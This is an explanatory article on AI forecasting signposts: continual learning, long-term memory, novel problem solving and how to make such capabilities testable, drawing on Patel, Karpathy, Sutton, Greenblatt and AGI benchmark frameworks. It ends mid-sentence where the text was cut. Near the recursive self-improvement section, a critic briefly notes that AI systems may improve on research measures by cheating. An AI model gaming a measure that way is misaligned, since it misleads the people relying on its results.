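# Missing-Capability Milestones: Continual Learning, Novel Problem Solving and Other Signposts for AI Timelines

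## What is a missing-capability milestone?

A missing-capability milestone is the first clear appearance of an ability that current AI systems seem to lack, when someone has proposed that appearance as a reason to change forecasts of how soon AI will transform society. The idea comes from AI forecasting, and it usually starts from a comparison between a person and a language model in the same job. (A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another.)

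Suppose a small video channel hires an editor. In the first week, the editor makes many small mistakes, such as cutting too late and writing titles that don't suit the channel. The editor learns from the owner's complaints and from seeing which clips do well, and after six months hardly needs instructions. A language model in the same job might do better in the first week. But its weights, the numbers that training sets, will be the same six months later unless the developer has released a new model. Every session starts from those weights, so whatever the model picked up in earlier sessions has to be supplied again as text.

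The example comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who considers this lack of learning a major bottleneck. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

That makes the AI editor a signpost, an observable event that someone says should change beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. In this field, a person's timeline is their probability distribution over the arrival date rather than a single predicted year. For example, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company will have publicly released a model that passes a certain test of general intelligence, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, which leaves 20% for later or never.

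Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can precisely date such a change, so people who run surveys use definitions that are easier to measure. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers and the source of several forecasts below, used the term for AI that can autonomously perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

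Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term as shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour.

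People who disagree about what counts as AGI could still agree on a narrower question, such as whether an AI editor gets better over six months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model likely marks the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* collected reactions from researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. Joscha Bach thinks today's machines do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found it fast but without a creative spark. More facts about Astra would probably not settle this disagreement.

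### Milestones and trends

*Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* uses "milestone" for any specific capability on the path to AGI that can serve as an early indicator. A missing-capability milestone is narrower, because it must be an ability that AI systems go from lacking to having.

A trend, by contrast, is a measure that rises over time. The best-known one in AI is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* cites research by the evaluation group METR in which that length doubled about every seven months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months. A forecaster can extend such a trend. At the seven-month pace, AISI notes, models would complete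 month-long tasks half the time by 2030. An ability that has always scored zero gives a forecaster no trend to extend. So a forecaster who thinks AI still entirely lacks an essential ability can accept all of METR's data and still expect transformative AI to arrive late.

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* show both patterns. The total rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but both models scored zero in one of the ten areas, long-term memory storage. The areas count equally, so a model with perfect marks in the other nine and zero in memory storage would score 90%. Khoja's forecast above is for a score over 95%, which requires more than half of the points for memory storage.

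"Absent, then present" is a simplification, though. Patel expects a broken early version of on-the-job learning to come out well before any system that learns as a person does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, goes further. Greenblatt thinks current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and at getting much out of each piece of feedback, but that both gaps are more of degree than of kind. If that is right, the supposedly missing ability is another trend that nobody had charted well.

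### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each step, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. As a side effect, the weights come to store facts about the world.

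Developers then train the pretrained model further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, a variety that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. Instead, a person, a set of software tests or another model scores the model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

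All of this normally happens in large batches before release. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, so telling a deployed model that it did a good job does not change them. One reason developers do this is that training on new material can damage a network's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Another, according to Transformer, is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on everyone's feedback.

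Besides its weights, a deployed model can use its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. The window's maximum size in the company's flagship models is up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

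Models can improve from what is in their context window. A model shown four invoices sorted the way a particular firm likes them will probably sort the fifth correctly. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020. It can be very quick, but it doesn't change the weights, so the improvement disappears when the text leaves the window. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes current systems as having two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context window, with no pathway between them. The essay argues that AGI may be closer than most people expect if someone builds that pathway and no other major obstacle turns up, which is the simplest form of the reasoning behind a missing-capability milestone.

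Developers have meanwhile built workarounds for the gap into the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, notes and context. Two are often mentioned. The first, compaction, lets a long conversation continue past the context window's limit. When the window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise everything so far. The summary replaces the conversation, and the application then sends the held message to the model. Details can get lost in the summary.

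Written notes do a similar job between conversations. On Tuesday a user states a preference and the model writes it to a file. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the harness inserts the file before the user's first message. So an AI video editor with a good harness is somewhat better off than the opening example suggests, because by month six it has much longer notes, even though its weights are the same.

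It can be hard to tell from outside which part of such a system is responsible for a strength or a weakness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added resets to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the resets were useless. Someone who studied only the complete system could have missed both the original weakness and its disappearance.

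### Five abilities

Forecasters who reason in this way do not all have the same missing ability in mind. Five recur.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. Any mechanism counts, including new weights, notes, or a design that nobody has built yet. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats whether a system updates persistently during use as a more or less yes-or-no condition, and treats how efficiently it learns from those updates and how well it keeps its old skills as matters of degree. Learning on the job is continual learning on a real task from ordinary feedback, the way a new employee learns.

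Long-term memory is the ability to keep, update and use information from earlier sessions over weeks or months. Updating is easy to overlook. An assistant that stores a client's old and new addresses and picks between them at random has kept the information but not updated it.

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet is about sample efficiency.

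Novel problem solving is the ability to do tasks for which training supplied no ready method. The usual illustration is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

Autonomous scientific discovery means finding something new and valuable without a person choosing the question or steering the work. Most experts AISI interviewed in 2025 considered the failure to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming of AI systems at the time.

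These abilities overlap, and writers often conflate them. Khoja and Hiscott, for instance, treat "long-term memory storage" and "continual learning" as the same thing. But a system can remember without learning. An AI editor could store every correction the channel's owner ever made, recite them on request, and still cut the next video badly because it didn't recognise when they applied. A skill can also remain after the memory of learning it has gone, as it has for most people who can ride a bicycle.

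How fast a model learns is separate from whether the learning lasts. If a developer retrains a model every week on the sessions of thousands of users, the model learns continually, but it may need so many examples that one channel owner's forty corrections make no difference. In-context learning is quick but temporary. The human editor learns quickly and retains the lessons, and a model would need to do both for Patel's purposes.

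It is less clear how the last two abilities relate to the others. A system can solve a new kind of problem within a single session and remember nothing of it afterwards. Some discoveries, perhaps mathematical proofs, might also fit into one long session. But a year of laboratory work, in which each failed experiment changes the plan for the next, seems to require all four of the other abilities. So the five abilities do not form a sequence, and the arrival of one does not necessarily mean that the others are close.

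### Necessity and recognition

Two questions recur with every proposed milestone: is the ability really necessary, and how would anyone know that it had arrived?

If transformative AI requires some ability, then the probability of transformative AI by a given date cannot exceed the probability of that ability by the same date. For example, someone who thinks transformative AI requires human-like learning on the job, and who gives that ability a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, cannot consistently give transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2032. This limit doesn't apply if the ability is useful but not necessary.

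Some of AISI's experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. Others disagree. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at roughly their current level and never gained continual learning. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, four of the six researchers who answered gave a probability above 50% that the first transformative AI systems will be continual learners. That is much weaker than a consensus that the ability is required, and it comes from a very small survey that its organisers call low-effort.

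People disagree partly because they define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* includes long-term memory among the ten abilities it scores, so a system needs it to get a full score. OpenAI's definition refers only to outperforming people at work, so any substitute for long-term memory would be enough, however clumsy, as long as the work got done.

It is difficult to recognize when a milestone has been reached because people describe these abilities in ordinary language. Patel's AI editor must have as much "deep understanding" of the channel as a human would, and a test would need to turn that into something measurable. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), the full AISI study, makes a start by setting out eight indicators of progress and suggesting further evidence relevant to each. For original insight, the suggested evidence includes AI-written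 papers in top-tier journals, which is observable but also depends on what journals choose to accept.

It also matters which system is examined. A model may show an ability natively, with minimal outside software, or only in scaffolded form, with a harness that supplies notes or retrieves documents. The continual-learning survey drew two objections that its draft definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes down new skills for itself. Another respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, but said it would be about 65% if the question had asked for working prototypes that were not yet widely used because of cost, reliability or security.

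## Why do some forecasters say that AI lacks something essential?

Patel's view grew out of his own work building small tools with language models, such as tools to tidy up automatic transcripts and pick out clips worth posting. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours on this before writing the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. Patel rated the models five out of ten at them, but he was more bothered that they never improved.

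He thinks employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. His own editors became very good without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their job.

A user can't teach a language model in that way. The user can reword the instructions, but Patel found that this produced nothing close to the improvement he sees in employees. Reinforcement learning can improve a model, but someone has to set up practice tasks and a way to score them for every part of the work.

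Patel compares a language model starting a new session to a beginner trying to learn the saxophone from notes on other students' mistakes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. However good the notes become, no beginner will be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them.

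Models do improve within a session. When Patel replaced a bad paragraph with his own and showed it to the model, its next suggestions were often good. But the model lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Patel doubts that compaction can preserve this, because a text summary loses tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people have trouble putting into words. Even in programming, where most of the work is text, he found that Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) often undid an improvement they had made together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

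Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years, even if progress stalled. Patel agreed that models would take over many tasks, but not that they could work as employees. His 25% figure is a guess by someone with close experience of one small media business, and nobody can check it because progress didn't stop.

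### What AI companies pay for

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on AI companies' purchases of large numbers of reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated tasks in which a model practises a skill, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and receives a score. People don't have to practise using every program they might need. Patel concludes that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

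Patel gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AGI to take a long time. Her recent work had included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes the biologist valuable. Laboratories prepare slides differently, and every job contains many small judgements like this one. Building a separate training process for each, he argues, would cost more than it saved.

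The macrophage example is more convincing than the either-or argument. A company that expected a human-like learner in 2029 could still make money in 2026 from a model that had practised Excel. Patel also concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for every customer. By June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he was also describing such training as what makes an agent competent enough to start gaining real experience. So the spending suggests only that companies don't expect human-like learners to arrive before the investment pays off.

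The same essay has a better argument for why more of this training might not be enough. To improve a model at programming, a company can run a thousand instances of it on identical copies of a software project and reinforce whatever succeeds. It can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. The company could build an imitation shopping site, but it is hard to see how anyone could simulate Texas in 1948 so that a model could practise winning a Senate seat. In business, it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. A learner in such fields gets few attempts and has to learn a lot from each. Patel accepts that skills from fields where practice is easy might carry over to these, and calls whether they will an open empirical question.

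### Karpathy, Sutton and LeCun

Other well-known researchers think something is missing, but they don't all describe the same gap. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer, though he emphasises how much worse models generalise than people do.

In the October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, told Patel that agents had many shortcomings. They weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well, and didn't remember what people told them. To explain the memory problem, he said that during the day he builds up something like a context window, and while he sleeps his brain distils some of it into its weights. Language models have no such phase. He also compared AI systems to a brain with missing parts. The network resembles cortex, but nothing obviously corresponds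 to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories.

Karpathy had a different complaint about programming. He had just written nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, with his own routine for coordinating eight processors. The models he consulted kept suggesting the standard routine that most code on the internet uses. He suspected they relied too much on remembered knowledge, and wanted researchers to remove some of it while keeping a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability.

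Karpathy doubted that continual learning would emerge just from training models across many sessions, but he didn't expect a single breakthrough to provide everything that was missing either. He had once rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits and applied 33 years of algorithmic improvements, which halved its errors. Reducing them further also took more data and computation. He expected future progress to need a similar combination, and thought the problems could be solved in about a decade, based on his intuition from some 15 years in the field.

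Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The Decoder reported that Karpathy said agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" that December. He credited better models and their ability to stay on task for longer, neither of which involves learning from one session to the next. Agents became far more useful to him without the sleep-like phase he had described, which suggests that, at least in programming, something else had been holding them back.

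Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to language models. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that "continual learning" is an odd phrase because all learning is continual. He finds it strange to train a system and then freeze it. He thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

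Sutton and Javed base this on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and must be constantly updated. If so, no amount of training before release will be enough. They consider synthetic data (computer-generated training material) a big mistake, but they believe catastrophic forgetting is curable. The hypothesis is plausible, since no training run could include the complaints that a channel's owner will make next month. But it shows only that a system must take in new information after training. A system can do that by reading notes, and Sutton would need a further argument to show that this isn't good enough.

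Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about how much an AI should have built in before it learns from experience. He thinks Sutton wants to build something like an animal, with a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. But a zebra can run within minutes of birth, he argues, because evolution has already built in a great deal. Karpathy regards pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel responded that evolution seems to supply mainly a way of learning, rather than the knowledge itself.

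Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network that Karpathy reproduced, thinks the most important missing part is a world model, which would let a system predict how a situation will change and try out plans before acting. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and attributes this to years of learning how the physical world behaves. LeCun did not expect larger language models to be enough, and proposed a different design that would learn to predict abstract features of what comes next instead of every detail.

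So an AI editor that improved for six months by keeping good notes could make Patel lose his bet and still lack what Sutton or LeCun considers essential.

### Must AI learn as people do?

Patel infers what AI would need to be useful from how people become useful. Several replies to his June 2025 essay questioned that inference. Nathan Lambert argued that AI need not learn as people do. Rohit, a commenter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, asked whether transforming the economy requires humanlike labour, or whether firms could reorganise their work around what models can already do.

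Mowshowitz thought that several of Patel's difficulties had fairly ordinary solutions. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a good set and load them at the start of every session. If a model keeps undoing an optimisation, the programmer could put the reason for it in a comment beside the code, where the model will see it, though Mowshowitz wasn't certain that this already worked. He also disputed the saxophone analogy, because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of context and restart the same "student" from the same state as often as necessary.

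The saxophone example also favours Patel's argument, because playing an instrument is a physical skill and words convey physical skills badly. Office workers already pass on a lot of what they know through manuals and handover notes, though not all of it. Knowing which clip will appeal to an audience, for example, may be hard to put into writing, as musical skill is. The analogy makes it plausible that some skills can't be taught through text, but it doesn't show how many jobs depend on them.

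Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay and had a similar timeline, but he questioned whether learning was the main bottleneck. He thought that people mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same using a colleague's comments or the model's own assessment. He expected this to work better as models improved at assessing themselves and using feedback. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks, if someone made it easy to use.

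Greenblatt's other objection was that something other than an inability to learn on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, he said, agents could not match a software engineer who had only three hours to work. Three hours leaves little room for learning, so he attributed the failure to models being confused or bad at acting independently. Karpathy's change of mind six months later fits this explanation well. Greenblatt accepted that learning might be the limit for an AI video editor.

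Patel's June 2026 essay addresses a related challenge: if a new employee needs six months to become useful, why not put six months of experience into the context window? Dwarkesh Podcast gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older model with 70 billion weights. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into those weights, which at 16 bits per weight is about 0.075 bits per token. For each token in its context window, the model stores 320 kilobytes to refer back to, which is about 35 million times as much.

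At that rate, a million tokens of context would occupy 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the model's weights. Patel concludes that a system can't keep learning simply by adding to its context. He thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, and that this compression helps them generalise. But he also mentions newer designs that store context in less memory, and says he doesn't think architecture is the fundamental bottleneck. The calculation therefore shows that long contexts needed a lot of memory in one model, but it doesn't rule out continual learning through added context.

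In August 2026, Patel repeated the saxophone analogy in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and still denied that AI could do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on files passed from session to session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues the opposite, that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) partly agrees. His coding assistant had built up seven megabytes of notes by September, and he found its memory almost indistinguishable from learning. However, he was impressed by how much the assistant knew, while Patel doubts that notes can carry a skill.

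None of this establishes that transformative AI needs human-like learning. Patel makes a good case that people rely on it, and that the models of 2025 were poor substitutes for employees partly because they lacked it. To show that AI needs it too, he would also have to rule out longer context, better notes, cheap fine-tuning and reorganised work as substitutes, alone or combined. He may be right about jobs that depend on unspoken local knowledge. He also doesn't claim that human-like learning would be sufficient. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and that he would then be naming other things AI still needed.

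### Getting there without it

Even if an ability is necessary, AI systems that lack it might help people invent it. In a comment on the June 2025 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that once AI could program better than any person, research would speed up so much that an advance seemingly years away, such as flexible learning on the job, might arrive within the same year.

In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out the algorithm for AGI, a problem people had been trying to solve for most of a century.

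Eleven months later, Patel had come round to this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said it was probably at least most of a decade away. AI's success in mathematics did much to persuade him. It had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of its own. He now argues that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because companies care mainly about whether a new method works, and a system with great persistence and wide knowledge can try a great many methods.

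In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, later in November, he said that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects such narrow systems to speed up AI research until it produces systems without this limitation.

In a reply to Patel on X, Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second comes close to measuring the ability he thinks is missing. If he is right, AI that can't learn an editor's job could soon help build a system that can, so its failure at the job would be weak evidence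 that transformative AI is far away.

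## How can a vague capability be turned into a test?

Patel's forecast about the AI video editor has a date and a probability, but two people could watch the same editor for six months and disagree about whether the forecast had come true. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicts that AI will learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. The video editor is only an example, and to judge it, Patel would have to guess how a human hired instead would have done.

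In the same essay, Patel made a forecast that would be easier to settle. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the US tax authority. An accountant could check the result. But a system that had practised on millions of tax returns might pass in its first week without learning anything from Patel, so passing wouldn't show that it could learn on the job, which is the ability he considers missing.

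### What a usable test needs

A test of the AI editor needs a threshold, for example that the channel's owner corrects no more cuts per episode than with a human editor, and it has to specify which human editor. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people, which tasks or what conditions, and that these choices largely determine whether an AI meets the standard. An AI editor might do better than someone who joined the channel on the same day but worse than someone who has worked there for five years.

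*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), recommends testing the person and the AI under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For the editor, that means the same footage and the same complaints from the owner. The paper also recommends test material that developers haven't seen, because a system trained on the answers may simply remember them. Patel's own podcast would therefore be a poor place for the trial, since years of episodes are online and a model could have learned the show's style in training.

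Prior skill can also be mistaken for learning. An editor that is excellent in month six may have been just as good in week one, and even a rise in its scores could come from easier footage. To check, testers can give the final week's footage to a second copy of the same system that lacks the six months' experience. Apart from luck, any difference between the copies' results is then due to what the first one learned.

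A test can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the owner might make fewer corrections because they are tired of making them. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that language-model benchmarks with low construct validity can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research.

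Someone also has to decide borderline cases, preferably under rules set before the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives an example from a prediction market, where people bet on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. That included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which leaves it unclear whether half an hour stuck in a lift would count if he missed an important meeting.

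A judge with money or a reputation at stake might give whichever answer is convenient. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the criterion false. In Patel's version, the same person makes the forecast, employs the editor and announces the result.

### Ten tasks and a bet

There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, but researchers have proposed many. One approach is to list varied tasks instead of choosing a single job. Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published such a list on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of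 these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Answer similar questions about new novels, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
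5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
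10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

One might expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks. The next two require expertise, and the last four are at the limits of what the most capable people can do. Both men regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality. If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Developers may tailor a system to each task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

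The judges, whom both men must agree on, can consult anyone and take months to decide. They judge whether AI could do a task at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI can pass a task even if no company has tried it. This is sensible, since companies may not profit from building an AI that knows when to laugh at a film. But the judges may have to decide whether AI could do a task without seeing it try.

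Some tasks became more precise after publication. Obituaries must now match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The proof task changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must now convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, with proofs that build on results already in computer-checked libraries. Two strangers could probably agree on whether an AI had done this more easily than on whether its writing was "Pulitzer-caliber".

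Eight out of ten is an awkward threshold for testing missing abilities, because AI could fail the two most relevant tasks and Brundage would still win. Those tasks are the unfamiliar video game, which requires quick learning and novel problem solving, and the Nobel-calibre discovery. No task requires a system to remember anything from one month to the next, so a system that met the threshold might still be unable to work as Patel's editor.

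The threshold is also very demanding, because at least two successes must come from the four hardest tasks. A commenter on the announcement thought the books, screenplays and discoveries went beyond AGI and verged on superintelligence. If so, Brundage could lose even if AGI had arrived. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance.

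### Profiles of abilities

A profile gives separate scores for several abilities instead of one verdict. *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which scores on mental tests rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, which the paper divides among narrower tests. GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored as follows:

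| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

To test long-term memory storage, a grader shows the AI something new. After the AI has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the grader opens a new session, switches off external tools such as internet search, and checks what the AI remembers. Four of the ten points are for associations: two for linking things such as faces and voices to names, one for applying a user's preferences and corrections without a reminder, and one for carrying out a procedure, such as an invented cipher. Three points are for remembering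 the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for recalling details such as phone numbers and diagrams exactly. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zeros describe systems from 2025 or earlier.

The paper supplies task descriptions and examples rather than one fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the test and lets graders use better questions as they become available. But there is no fixed judge, and the paper accepts that different people may reach different scores.

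Khoja and Hiscott used the profile for forecasting by estimating what it would take to close each gap. They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage. Closing that gap would take a breakthrough, perhaps comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering.

The total score is less informative than the separate scores for each ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally because other strengths can then make up for a zero in memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries a different average. In working memory, GPT-5 gets 100% for text, 50% for tasks that combine different kinds of input, 25% for images and 0% for sound. The ordinary average is 44%. A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root,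 so a single zero makes the result zero. Even with a tiny number in place of the zero, GPT-5's result is only about 2%.

Which average is better depends on whether the abilities can substitute for one another. A video editor's perfect memory for text wouldn't make up for forgetting every sound. *A Definition of AGI* itself recommends reporting the whole profile, not just the total.

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten headings, but it separates learning from memory, so failing to take in a new fact counts as a failure of learning and losing it later as a failure of memory. Each score would be the percentage of people the AI outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack such a robust human comparison.

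So far, their framework is a plan. The example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the paper finds large gaps in the available tests for learning and other areas. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would usually test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. An AI editor that relies on written notes might therefore do well on their tests and badly on those in *A Definition of AGI*.

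### Rewriting "AI can learn on the job"

Forecasters have tried several ways to make this claim precise. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a question about a significant advance in continual learning. To qualify, a model should remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human". One trader looked at a continual learning benchmark and asked what score would count.

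Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, which refers to a public ranking of AI models, is much more exact. To count, a model must update its weights automatically during or after users' sessions, and each update must build on earlier ones. The question's creator added these conditions in January 2026, after noticing that Google already let customers fine-tune one of its Gemini models and that the original wording didn't clearly exclude this. The change meant that people who had already bet were now betting on a slightly different question. The new wording is clear because it specifies a mechanism. It therefore excludes a system that learns a job very well from notes, but would include one that stored new facts in its weights and never got better at any job.

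In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 80% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028. They described the breakthrough as a model that learns over weeks from mistakes and written feedback, and generally doesn't repeat those mistakes. Their test for it is a score of at least 8 out of 10 for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. But only two of the 10 points are for applying a user's corrections and carrying out a procedure. A system that failed at both could still pass, without learning from its mistakes, by earning the other eight points for remembering things like faces, stories and phone numbers.

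A question closer to Patel's meaning might read:

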